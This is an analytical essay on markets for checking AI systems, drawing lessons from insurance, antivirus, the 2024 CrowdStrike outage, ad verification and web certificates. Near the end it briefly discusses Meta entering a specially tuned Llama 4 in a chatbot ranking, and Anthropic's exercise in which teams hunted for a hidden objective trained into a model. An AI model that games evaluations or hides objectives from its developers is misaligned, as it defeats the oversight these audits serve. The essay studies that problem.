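Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. The gain can be largest where companies previously had too little reason to take care, for instance because the harm would fall on strangers. AI developers also have less reason to take care because they are racing one another for customers and because their competitors share the benefits of any safety research they pay for.

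The historical evidence on whether insurers reduce risk is mixed. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over that period, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to insurers. In computer-security insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransom payments.

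Trout describes another failure in that market. After a breach, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This made a lawsuit easier to defend but left the company less able to prevent the next breach. Trout says insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections, and that disclosure laws would make it harder to withhold findings. Nobody has tested insurance in a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat, so the case for it rests on theory and histories like these.

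Trout also warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve little, because developers could satisfy it with a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, and would then be assessing themselves again. Trout would ban pure captives and require cover only for catastrophic harm, ideally from a single *mutual*, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful. But a mutual with six members might still be lenient about a danger that none of them expected to pay for.

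Weil and Trout disagree about where insurers can help most. Weil trusts them to price losses that are fairly likely. Trout expects the largest gains from rare disasters, because an insurer with a lot of money at risk and no past claims to rely on has to study the danger itself. Both could be right about losses large enough to worry an insurer but not to bankrupt it. Insurers might still refuse to cover such losses, even if the law required developers to buy insurance. As a last resort, Trout would have the government make insurers offer this coverage through a joint company.

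### Writing the standard and selling the policy

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, tests AI agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors. Before fully accrediting one auditor, Sensiba, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Sensiba calls Cresta its client, which suggests that the audited company still hires the auditor. An auditor that wants more of this work has to satisfy both its client and AIUC.

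In AIUC's defence, an insurer that certifies dangerous agents should lose money when they cause harm, but this protection works only if the insurer bears enough of the losses. Some insurance sellers earn a commission on policies backed by other firms' capital, and can profit from growth before the claims arrive. If a company takes the certificate but not the policy, AIUC has no claim to pay when the agent fails. A policy could also exclude a harm that the certificate appears to cover.

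If an outside body accredited certifiers, as UKAS does for ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC would have one fewer of these jobs. AIUC could also publish how many certified agents it insures and how often they lead to claims. If certified agents caused as many losses as similar uncertified ones, buyers and rival insurers would have good reason to ignore the certificate.

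## Security software for Windows, from independent industry to built-in feature

AIUC has to persuade customers to want its certificate. A platform provider can enter a market more easily by adding a service to a product that customers already use, which is known as *platform entry*. Microsoft entered the antivirus market with a paid product in 2006, replaced it with a free one in 2009 and built virus protection into Windows in 2012. The independent firms lost much of their share of the home market, but the industry kept growing.

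### A $4 billion gap

Early personal computers had little defence against viruses. John McAfee began selling antivirus software in 1987, and Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus in 1991. Microsoft put a scanner licensed from another firm into MS-DOS in 1993 but left it out of Windows 95. New viruses kept appearing, so vendors sold yearly subscriptions to updates. They sometimes gave away a basic product, hoping to earn money from renewals.

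The industry's worldwide revenue reached $4.0 billion in 2005, according to Gartner figures in SC Media's *The Month*. Symantec took 53.6% of that ($2.15 billion), McAfee 18.8% and the Japanese firm Trend Micro 13.8%. Virus Bulletin's *Big bucks* (2006) reports that consumers supplied 48.5% of the revenue and businesses the rest.

The consumer market was already vulnerable. The Register (2006) reported that Gartner saw consumer antivirus becoming a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price, and that vendors were responding by adding firewalls and other tools.

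### From $49.95 to nothing

Microsoft first bought the security expertise it lacked. It acquired the antivirus program RAV from a Romanian firm in 2003, the anti-spyware company Giant in 2004, and Sybari, which protected business email, in 2005. The RAV technology went into Windows Live OneCare, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Debuts Windows Live OneCare*. OneCare also included a firewall and backups.

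Microsoft (2006) priced OneCare at $49.95 a year for three computers, about $20 less than competing products (Naraine, 2006, *Microsoft Releases OneCare Pricing Details*). Virus Bulletin's *OneCare pounds competitors* (2006) reported that OneCare, helped by heavy discounts, took more than 15% of over-the-counter sales in the US in July. An analyst at NPD, the firm that collected the sales figures, attributed the success to its price, because a first version couldn't compete on features (InternetNews, *Microsoft OneCare Jumps Out To A Big Start*).

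The early success faded. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft steals market share* (2007) reports that OneCare had 4.4% of US retail sales in the last quarter of 2006. Norton's share had fallen from 76% to 64.7% over the year. Even if every OneCare buyer would otherwise have chosen Norton, OneCare can explain less than half of that loss. Two smaller rivals, CA and Trend Micro, together gained 4 percentage points. The figures exclude copies sold through internet providers and computer makers.

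Symantec's chief executive, John Thompson, blamed Microsoft's OneCare for the industry's price competition and told reporters that its pricing had looked "monopolistic" to some at his company, according to ABC News' *Symantec CEO Blasts Microsoft Pricing Practices*. Norton 360, which Symantec sold to compete with OneCare, cost $79.99 for three computers. The head of Kaspersky's US business told eWeek that list prices had been falling for years before Microsoft entered the market, though he expected OneCare to make the price war worse. Kaspersky still charged about $60 for one computer and had no plans to cut its price.

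Microsoft stopped selling OneCare in 2009 and released a free program, Security Essentials, that September. Three years later it built full virus protection into Windows 8 under the name Windows Defender. In its December 2011 count of installed products, the security company OPSWAT (2011) found that the three most common worldwide were all free. Two of them, from Avast and Avira, were ahead of Security Essentials, so Microsoft was not the only firm driving the price towards zero.

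After Windows 8 appeared, Microsoft led worldwide with 25.4% of antivirus installations, while Avast had 23.6% and Symantec 7.6%, according to PRWeb's *Most Windows 8 Users Have Multiple Antivirus Products Installed*. Avast was back in front in a later OPSWAT count, with 21.4% to Microsoft's 19.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Market share of antivirus vendors and products*. Microsoft gained a large share by building antivirus software into Windows, but people still installed other products.

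### Why businesses kept paying

A free product reduces what a paid one is worth, even if the paid one is better. Suppose a family's computer encounters two dangerous files a year, and each would cost the family $200 in lost time and repairs. A $40 product that stops 95% of them saves $380, so it is worth buying. If Windows already stops 90% at no charge, the same product saves only another $20, which is less than its price.

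For a company where one infected computer costs $5,000, the better product still saves $500 a year. Sellers therefore had good reason to focus on businesses, and that part of the market grew. Business customers spent about $2.1 billion on antivirus in 2005. In 2026 Gartner put the market for *endpoint protection*, which covers laptops, servers and other devices, at $18 billion, according to IT Channel Oxygen. The newer products look for viruses and also record what happens on each device so that specialists can investigate a break-in.

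The old market leaders sold their business divisions, Symantec to the chip maker Broadcom in 2019 and McAfee in 2021. Part of McAfee's became Trellix. CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, took many of their customers, and Microsoft pursued the same market. The research firm IDC put Microsoft's share of modern endpoint security at 16.4% in the year to mid-2022, close behind CrowdStrike's 17.7%. By 2024 Microsoft's share was 28.6%, according to IDC figures that Microsoft published. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*, John Snyder, who runs a firm that sells Microsoft products, said he could see less need for outside tools if Microsoft's were powerful enough.

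In May 2026 CrowdStrike began selling a service in which its experts search for intruders that Microsoft Defender has missed. The service lets CrowdStrike earn money even from customers who choose Microsoft's security software, and it is harder for Microsoft to include free with Windows than a scanner is because it depends on experts' time.

The consumer business also survived, mostly inside one company. Gen, which owns Norton and Avast, had revenue of $5.0 billion in the year to April 2026. Gen (2026) attributes $3.34 billion of this to its "cyber safety" products, up 5% in a year. After inflation, that is roughly the size of the entire consumer antivirus market in 2005, which was worth about $1.95 billion at the time. Gen has nearly 500 million users, but only 79 million are paying customers. Its fastest-growing division sells identity protection and financial services, and that division's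 revenue more than doubled to $1.66 billion.

These figures don't show how much Microsoft's entry reduced its rivals' sales. pganapati (2006) pointed out that Symantec's and McAfee's consumer sales rose in the months after OneCare's launch. SC Media reported that Symantec's revenue from all security software grew by 8% in 2007, while the market grew by nearly 20%. Growing demand kept Symantec's sales rising even as its market share fell.

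### The dispute over the kernel

Microsoft's rivals also needed access to Windows. The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's hardware. Code that runs there has no restrictions, and if it fails, the whole computer stops. According to Stratechery, antivirus firms altered the Windows kernel so their software could monitor every other program, although Microsoft never officially supported this. Virus writers used the same method to hide their viruses.

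Microsoft responded with PatchGuard, a feature that blocks such alterations. In a 2006 open letter, McAfee's chief executive objected that if Microsoft alone protected everybody, "when it fails, it fails for 97% of the world's desktops". He added that independent firms had no conflict of interest because they didn't own the operating system. Symantec complained to European regulators, who had ordered Microsoft in 2004 to open up other products to competitors.

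McAfee exaggerated the immediate threat from PatchGuard. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* notes that PatchGuard applied only to 64-bit Windows, and that Microsoft, largely out of consideration for firms like McAfee, had left it out of the 32-bit versions most people then used.

European regulators warned Microsoft not to reduce competition by adding security features to Windows Vista (Hines, 2006, *Back in the Doghouse*). In October 2006 Microsoft gave way and promised new *application programming interfaces* (APIs), official channels through which other software can request information or services from Windows. Rivals could use them to get information from the kernel without altering it. A Gartner analyst told CRN that the compromise was acceptable (*Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*), but McAfee complained a week after the pledge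 that Microsoft had not carried it out, according to CDRinfo.

Three years later, Microsoft made the promise more formal in a public undertaking to the European Commission (Microsoft, 2009). It agreed that any Windows API used by its own security products would also be available to competitors. If publishing an API would create a security risk, Microsoft would license it to competitors royalty-free. Microsoft could end the commitment after ten years by giving a year's notice.

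This rule let the Commission judge fair access by what Microsoft gave itself, without working out how much access an antivirus firm required.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file. The company's software read the file inside the kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer instead of one program. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already failed. Many crashed again each time they started, and someone had to repair them one by one. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and shops couldn't take card payments. The Internet Governance Project (2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion in damage.

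Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) traced the crashes to CrowdStrike's driver, a program that runs in the kernel. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by testing the file properly or sending it to a few customers first.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed the 2009 undertaking, saying it prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple does its own system. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security and had never raised such a concern before or after the crash (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*).

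The text of the undertaking mostly supports the Commission. It requires equal access and doesn't mention the kernel, so Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered rivals the same APIs. It could also have ended the commitment from December 2019. A stricter PatchGuard wouldn't have helped, because it stops software from altering the kernel's own code, and CrowdStrike's driver ran alongside that code. But Microsoft had a reasonable point that moving all security products out of the kernel would be difficult in practice. It would have had to build a good alternative, and rivals had fought hard the last time it restricted them.

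Outside access clearly created a safety risk, but it is less clear that a single supplier would have been safer. Suppose 20 security firms each protect 5% of computers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of sending out an update that crashes all its customers' computers. On average, 1% of computers would crash each year, the same as if one firm with a 1% chance protected them all. With 20 firms, the chance of at least one such update in a year is 18% rather than 1%, but each would crash only 5% of computers rather than all of them.

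Smaller crashes are usually easier to survive, because a hospital with working computers can take patients from one without them. Stieffatre's *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout* reports that the Commission made a similar argument. Stratechery argues, in favour of a single supplier, that Microsoft has more reason than anyone to avoid crashing Windows. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, answered that Microsoft had made serious security mistakes of its own, and that customers might never notice a failure that let in spies. Customers should want Microsoft to protect every computer only if it is much more careful than its rivals.

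### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft invited security firms and government officials to a summit in September 2024 to find an alternative to running security software in the kernel. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024), from the British security company Sophos, explained why firms would not simply leave the kernel. Sophos had five kernel drivers, which let its software see activity almost as it happened, block an attack before it did damage, and keep working when an attacker had taken over part of Windows.

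Microsoft gave partners a private preview of a replacement, the Windows endpoint security platform, in July 2025, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025). It made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* describes how it works. A security product runs outside the kernel, like an ordinary program. Windows monitors files, running programs, the registry (which stores settings) and certain other system resources, and notifies the product of relevant events. The product can then have Windows block them. If a faulty rule stops the computer from starting, Windows has ways to recover.

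Security vendors are only beginning to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first products using it by the end of 2026, while CrowdStrike's version and a preview of Microsoft's own Defender should follow in early 2027. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI expect to be ready by mid-2027. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that the platform was an optional alternative to kernel drivers when Microsoft released it in preview. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests that its driver will stay for now. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that security software running outside the kernel can still freeze or apply a bad rule, although the fault should be easier to contain.

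The change also gives Microsoft more control. A firm that relies entirely on the platform may have to wait for Microsoft to report the right kind of event before it can look for a new kind of attack, whereas a firm with its own driver can start as soon as its engineers know how. David Weston, who runs Windows security at Microsoft, acknowledged to CRN that the company competes with these firms but said it was in its interest for them to succeed. The fairest test will be whether Defender eventually works under the same limits as competing products.

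### Who tests the antivirus products

Antivirus software is a credence good too, since a computer that runs normally may not have been exposed to a virus. Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and SE Labs in Britain compare products by testing them against thousands of harmful files and websites. They also check how often a product blocks something harmless.

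Vendors usually pay to take part in the regular tests, so this is another market in which the auditee pays. But a laboratory runs many competing products through the same test and publishes the results together, which gives a protection against favouritism that a single audit lacks. A laboratory that favoured one client would be cheating all the others, who know the subject well enough to complain.

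Clients can still influence what a laboratory studies. In 2013 Microsoft commissioned AV-Comparatives to analyse the prevalence of the viruses that each product had missed (AV-Comparatives, 2013). Microsoft asked it to include only products that were in the main public tests in both 2013 and 2014. AV-Comparatives disclosed this rule, which didn't depend on the results. But the rule excluded any firm that had stopped taking part, and Symantec was missing from the list.

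Some vendors have cheated on these tests. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and the British tester Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them a version of its product that relied on a Bitdefender scanning engine, which was switched off in the version most customers used. The laboratories withdrew the product's awards for that year. Soon afterwards they penalised another Chinese company, Tencent, for adding features that improved its test scores but did little for users.

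The laboratories could catch Qihoo because anyone could download the public version and compare it with the one submitted for testing. The same check works for publicly available AI models. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking of chatbots, and outsiders soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version people could download. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a model that a developer uses only internally.

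Vendors and laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization in 2008 to agree on fair testing methods. Laboratories that follow its standard announce a test in advance, disclose how they are funding it and let vendors comment on the results. Vendors therefore help set the rules for tests of their own products, which worried one laboratory, NSS Labs. In 2018 it sued the organisation and three vendors, including CrowdStrike and Symantec, accusing them of conspiring to avoid testers who didn't follow the standard. It dropped the case the following year, before any court had decided whether the accusation was true, and closed in 2020. AI assessors who write standards with developers could face similar suspicion.

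### How far the comparison holds for AI

The filter on the regional bank's chatbot is in much the same position as Norton AntiVirus in 2005. It protects the bank from hostile messages sent by outsiders, which the developer also wants to stop because a leak makes its model look bad. If the developer offered a free filter, it might be basic, but the developer would have little reason to make it fail. Independent filters would then sell best to customers for whom one missed attack is very expensive, so a bank might keep paying for one but a florist with a chatbot probably wouldn't.

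An audit, unlike a filter, may find fault with the platform provider itself. An AI developer can't supply an independent audit of its own models, but it has a stronger motive than Microsoft had to keep outsiders away, because a good audit can delay a model's launch, whereas good antivirus software made Windows more attractive no matter who sold it.

Auditors also have less help from competition law. Symantec could complain that Microsoft was favouring a competing product, and the 2009 undertaking defined fair access by reference to Microsoft's own products. A seller of AI filters could make the same complaint against a developer that sold its own filter. METR would struggle to make it, because developers don't sell audits of themselves. The closest equivalent to the undertaking would be a rule that assessors get the same access as the developer's own safety staff. METR proposed something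 similar in October, but a legislature would probably have to make it compulsory.

Antivirus firms were also strong because anyone could buy a copy of Windows, study it and sell protection directly to millions of paying customers. Symantec had more than $2 billion in yearly antivirus revenue when it challenged Microsoft, and none of it depended on Microsoft's approval. Assessors of frontier models lack both this open access and a mass market.

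The closest parallel with AI evaluation is the safety risk of giving outsiders access. CrowdStrike's driver and Irregular's test environment both gave an outside firm unusual power, and in each case a configuration error affected several large organisations at once. Microsoft's solution, a narrow channel that the platform provider controls, resembles OpenAI's decision to have METR and Redwood work on OpenAI's own devices. Such channels limit both the damage outsiders can do and what they can see. The restriction on what they can see matters more in AI, because a developer may have good reason to hide an embarrassing training run from Apollo, whereas Microsoft has little reason to hide a virus from Sophos.

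## Advertising verification and web certificates

Google and Facebook have had more reason than Microsoft to limit what outsiders can see, because they sell what outsiders want to check. An advertiser typically pays each time a platform shows its ad but can't see the screens where the ad appears. Some ads load at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down, and others go to *bots*, programs that visit web pages automatically, but the platform may bill for these as if a person had seen them.

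### Counting ads on somebody else's platform

DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Moat built businesses on this problem. On ordinary websites, they use a *tag*, a few lines of code that run in the visitor's browser and measure how much of the ad is on screen and for how long. The industry usually counts an ad as viewable if at least half of it stays on screen for one second, or two seconds for a video. The tag also collects the visitor's internet address and browser type, which the firms compare with lists of known bots and data centres. Some bots imitate people, so DoubleVerify also looks for odd patterns across billions of ads a day, according to its *DV 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

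Verifiers have much less freedom on the big platforms, which decide whether outside code may run and often supply data instead. In a blog post quoted by Digiday, Google wrote that outside firms could verify ads on its video partners' sites through Ads Data Hub, a Google-run system that gives outsiders totals rather than records of individual viewers. A verifier can analyse those totals but can't easily tell whether Google recorded the views correctly.

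DoubleVerify warns investors that platforms have significant control over how its tools work and may have data that it lacks. Several platforms offer competing tools at much lower prices or for free. Some also buy DoubleVerify's services for their own advertising, so in a dispute with one of them, DoubleVerify could lose both a customer and its access to the platform.

### Facebook's measurement errors

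In September 2016 Facebook admitted it had been overstating the average time people spent watching videos, because it had left out views of three seconds or less. Suppose five people watch a video for one second and five watch for nine. The true average is 5 seconds, but without the short views it is 9, which is 80% too high. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook told the media agency Publicis its overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%. IBTimes UK's *Facebook under fresh pressure as audit uncovers counting errors over video adverts* adds that the error had lasted two years, and that an internal review then found mistakes in other figures, including how many people saw a company's posts.

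Facebook said none of this had affected bills, but advertisers use such figures to decide where to spend their money. The Association of National Advertisers called on Facebook to have its figures accredited by the Media Rating Council (MRC), an American body that audits audience measurement. Facebook already used accredited outside firms such as Nielsen, but its own figures were not accredited, according to Fortune.

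Reuters (2017) reported that, less than five months after the first admission, Facebook agreed to an MRC audit and promised to provide the exact time, in milliseconds, that each ad was on display. It refunded some advertisers in May 2017 after further errors and began showing customers analysis from outside firms, according to Fortune (2018). Advertisers supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue and could spend their money elsewhere, which gave them far more bargaining power than a regional bank has over the developer of its chatbot.

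### Accreditation and fees

The Media Rating Council (MRC) accredits measurements made by other firms but makes none itself. According to its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), independent accountants inspect a firm's code, test its controls and check how it handles live traffic each year, and the council's members review the results. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this audit tests the measurement itself. DoubleVerify says its accreditations took years of auditing and a lot of money, which also makes it harder for new firms to compete.

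Advertisers pay for most verification. DoubleVerify earned $748.3 million in 2025, about 90% of it from advertisers and the rest from publishers and platforms checking the ad space they sold (DoubleVerify, 2026). Its average fee was about 7 cents per thousand ads, which adds 1.4% to the bill of an advertiser paying $5 per thousand. It had more than 2,500 customers, none of which supplied over 10% of its revenue. An AI assessor with six developers as clients could not spread its revenue that widely.

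### Bots that announced themselves

In March 2025 Adalytics, a small firm that analyses advertising, published evidence that ads had been reaching bots for years despite this checking. It had the unusual advantage of starting with visits it knew came from bots. Its report, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, used records from three bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes such as research and security. The records covered more than seven years and two million websites. One of the bots, HTTP Archive, openly identifies itself and had been on the industry's standard list of bots since 2013.

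Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands in these records. Some US Navy ads were shown to declared bots even though the ads' code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. In Adalytics' sample, an Integral Ad Science tool for publishers labelled 17% of visits by declared bots and 77% of visits by undeclared bots as human. Invoices and logs from some large advertisers also suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. More than a dozen people in the industry discussed the findings with AdExchanger, and all agreed that such bots are among the easiest to spot (AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics*).

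DoubleVerify (2025) replied that when a bot gets past its first filter, the company removes the visit from the billable count afterwards. It reviewed the 115 examples Adalytics had cited and found none of its own tags in 62 of them. It said it had detected every visit for which it still held full data. More than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a bot that doesn't identify itself as a bot. Integral Ad Science also disputed the Adalytics report.

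The Media Rating Council mostly defended the verifiers. Its standard requires them to remove bots from the count after an ad appears, and it discourages blocking them earlier, because the owner of a blocked bot can learn how the detection works. DoubleVerify also supplies only a list of suspected bots to the companies that bid for ad space, which decide how to use it. However, the council had not tested Adalytics' examples individually and had never audited the Integral Ad Science tool behind the 17% figure.

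The council's audits don't cover billing either. DoubleVerify's main defence is that advertisers don't pay for these visits, but its accreditation can't show whether that is true, which is what matters most to advertisers. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, since the auditors may have been right about the count even if an advertiser paid for bots. Checking the defence would require comparing invoices with the visits that DoubleVerify removed.

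DoubleVerify sued Adalytics. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland let most of the case proceed, including claims of defamation and false advertising, though it doubted parts of it, according to Tushnet's *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). Adalytics sells a competing service and had written that it publishes research partly to attract clients, so the court was willing to treat its report as possible advertising. An AI assessor that sells its services and publishes criticism of a rival's work could face a similar suit, and a small assessor might not be able to afford the legal costs.

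### What became of the three firms

Moat was independent for the shortest time. The software company Oracle bought it in 2017 for $850 million, according to exchange4media's *Oracle to shut down ad biz* (2024). Revenue at Oracle's advertising business, which included Moat, had shrunk to about $300 million by fiscal 2024 (MarTech's *Oracle says goodbye to the adtech business*), and Oracle closed the business in September 2024. Digiday's *The rise, stall and fall of Oracle’s advertising business* attributes the decline to privacy laws, the departure of founders and Facebook's decision to stop sharing data with third parties, among other causes. The two surviving verifiers tried to win Oracle's clients.

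Integral Ad Science had revenue of $530 million in 2024, AdExchanger reported. The private equity firm Novacap bought it in December 2025 for about $1.9 billion (Integral Ad Science's *IAS Announces Completion of Acquisition by Novacap*, 2025). DoubleVerify's growth slowed from 14% in 2025 to 3% in the second quarter of 2026 (DoubleVerify), and Nielsen has since bought the company for $2.15 billion (TheWrap's *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*). Both prices were well below the firms' peak market values, Digiday notes.

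This market therefore survived free tools from Google and Meta, whereas free antivirus software nearly destroyed the market for basic home protection. Advertisers kept paying for an outside count, even though much of the data came from the platforms.

### Who vouches for a website

Web certificates solve a simpler problem. When a customer opens the regional bank's website, the browser needs to check that the page comes from the bank. The bank's server sends a *certificate*, a file that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. A *certificate authority* signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Traditionally the bank pays the authority, so this is another auditee-pays market.

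The browser makers Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of certificate authorities they trust, and a browser shows a warning if a site's certificate comes from an authority that isn't on its maker's list. Any listed authority can normally vouch for any address, so a bank that buys its certificate from a careful authority can still be impersonated if a careless one issues a certificate for the bank's address to someone else.

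In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. The attack came to light in late August because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. An Iranian user saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google forum.

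Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. It had passed its audits, but investigators found weak passwords and no antivirus software on the servers they examined.

### Public logs

After DigiNotar, Google engineers designed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission to these logs. The bank can search the logs for its own address and investigate any certificate it didn't order.

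A log's operator might want to delete an embarrassing entry, so the design makes tampering visible. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains. Changing any certificate changes this final hash, which outsiders keep and compare. They can also check that a particular certificate is in the log. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is roughly a billion.

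In September 2015 Google discovered through the logs that Symantec, the antivirus company and one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said its staff had been running tests and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's count eventually passed 2,600. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find another batch.

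### Expelling a verifier

Google announced in March 2017 that poor checks by Symantec and its partners had cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said it had wrongly issued only 127. Both figures could be right, since a certificate can be correct even if nobody checked it properly.

Symantec had issued about 30% of all valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all overnight would have broken a large part of the web. Chrome phased out Symantec's old certificates and finished in October 2018. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the company.

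In 2024, Google decided that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, citing years of rule violations and broken promises to improve. There had been no break-in and no known victim. That spring, Entrust had delayed cancelling more than 26,000 certificates with a technical fault, although the rules required cancellation within days. Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates issued before a cut-off date in November, so websites had time to switch. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates and later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

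Browser makers can drop a certificate authority because the websites that used it can get new certificates elsewhere, often the same day. A bad authority also does browser makers some harm, since users blame an unsafe browser. But Google runs its own certificate authority and could gain from removing competitors. Mozilla separately decided to drop Entrust after a public discussion of the company's failures, which makes it less likely that Google dropped Entrust to remove a competitor.

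### The free certificate

When Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, a basic certificate often cost between $10 and $100 a year. The nonprofit, whose sponsors include Mozilla and Google, issues certificates for free. Its software gives the applicant a random code to place on the website, checks that the code is there and issues the certificate, with no employee involved. In 2019 it issued more than 400 million certificates on a budget of about $3.6 million, or about a cent each.

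By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Hosting companies began to include free certificates in their services, and the price of a basic certificate fell to zero for most websites. Commercial authorities kept selling checks of a company's legal identity and software for managing thousands of certificates. DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business almost two years after Let's Encrypt opened, which suggests that large customers still had reasons to pay.

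Relying on one large supplier has risks, even if it is a careful nonprofit. In early 2020, Let's Encrypt found a fault in one of its checks that affected about 3 million certificates. The rules required it to cancel them all within five days. It cancelled about 1.7 million and left the rest for a time, because cancelling them would have disrupted too many websites.

### Who would play each part for AI

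| Part | Advertising | Certificates | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under examination | Platform or publisher | Website | Developer |
| Main source of payment | Advertisers | Websites, or donors | Developers and donors |
| Control of the evidence | Mostly the platform | Open to anyone who visits the site | Developer |
| Power to expel a bad verifier | The MRC, by withdrawing accreditation | Browser makers | Nobody yet |
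| Public record | List of accredited services | A log of each certificate | Scattered reports |

The cloud companies that sell access to models are the closest equivalent to browser makers. Amazon, for example, could refuse to offer a new model unless an assessor it had approved had examined it. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic and would lose sales by refusing Claude, whereas Google lost very little by dropping Entrust. Governments and large banks could also keep lists of approved assessors and buy only models that a listed assessor had examined. They would have less money at stake in the developer's success, but most would need expert help to judge the assessors.

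A public log would be easier to build. Each assessor could record the scope of an engagement and a hash of the model before starting work, and add the report at the end. A developer that shopped for a favourable opinion would then leave entries without reports.

Expelling an assessor would be harder than expelling a certificate authority, because a developer that lost its assessor might wait months while one of the few other qualified groups learned its systems. It would be more like removing Symantec than removing DigiNotar. The Entrust approach could help. Developers would stop using the assessor for new reports, but its old reports would remain valid for a fixed period.

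Let's Encrypt is a useful precedent only for narrow claims that software can check. A nonprofit might offer a free test of whether a bank's chatbot still runs on the model that an assessor examined, but it couldn't cheaply investigate whether that model would deceive its developer.

The comparison is weakest in how mistakes are recognised. Google knew that it hadn't ordered Symantec's certificate, and Adalytics knew that its visitors were bots. Someone reading an assessor's report that a model showed no sign of deception has no known answer to check it against. An inspector could create one by planting a fault in a model and asking assessors to find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data.

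## When AI developers and security companies absorb the safety tools

The regional bank may buy its filter and testing program from small independent firms, but those firms may not stay independent for long. A larger company can absorb their products by buying the firms, by *bundling* a similar feature with something customers already pay for, or by giving similar software away. Microsoft did all three in antivirus within a decade. Both AI developers and security companies are now absorbing AI safety tools. The security companies already protect the bank's computers and want to protect its chatbot too.

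### Eleven takeovers

The table lists eleven takeovers announced since 2024 of firms that sold AI testing, protection or verification tools.

| Firm | What it sold | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Model tests and filters | Cisco | August 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Protect AI | Model scanning and protection | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Over $500 million (reported) |
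| Prompt Security | Controls on employees' use of AI | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250 million (reported) |
| CalypsoAI | Filters and attack tests | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Filters and attack tests | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million (reported) |
| Promptfoo | Attack tests and model comparisons | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance checks | Anaconda | August 2026 | Not disclosed |
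| Virtue AI | Attack tests and filters | Fortinet | August 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Opaque Systems | Protected hardware and proof of what ran on it | Anthropic | October 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring, tests and filters for agents | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | About $400 million (reported) |
| Dreadnode | Simulated attacks on models and agents | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | About $95 million (reported) |

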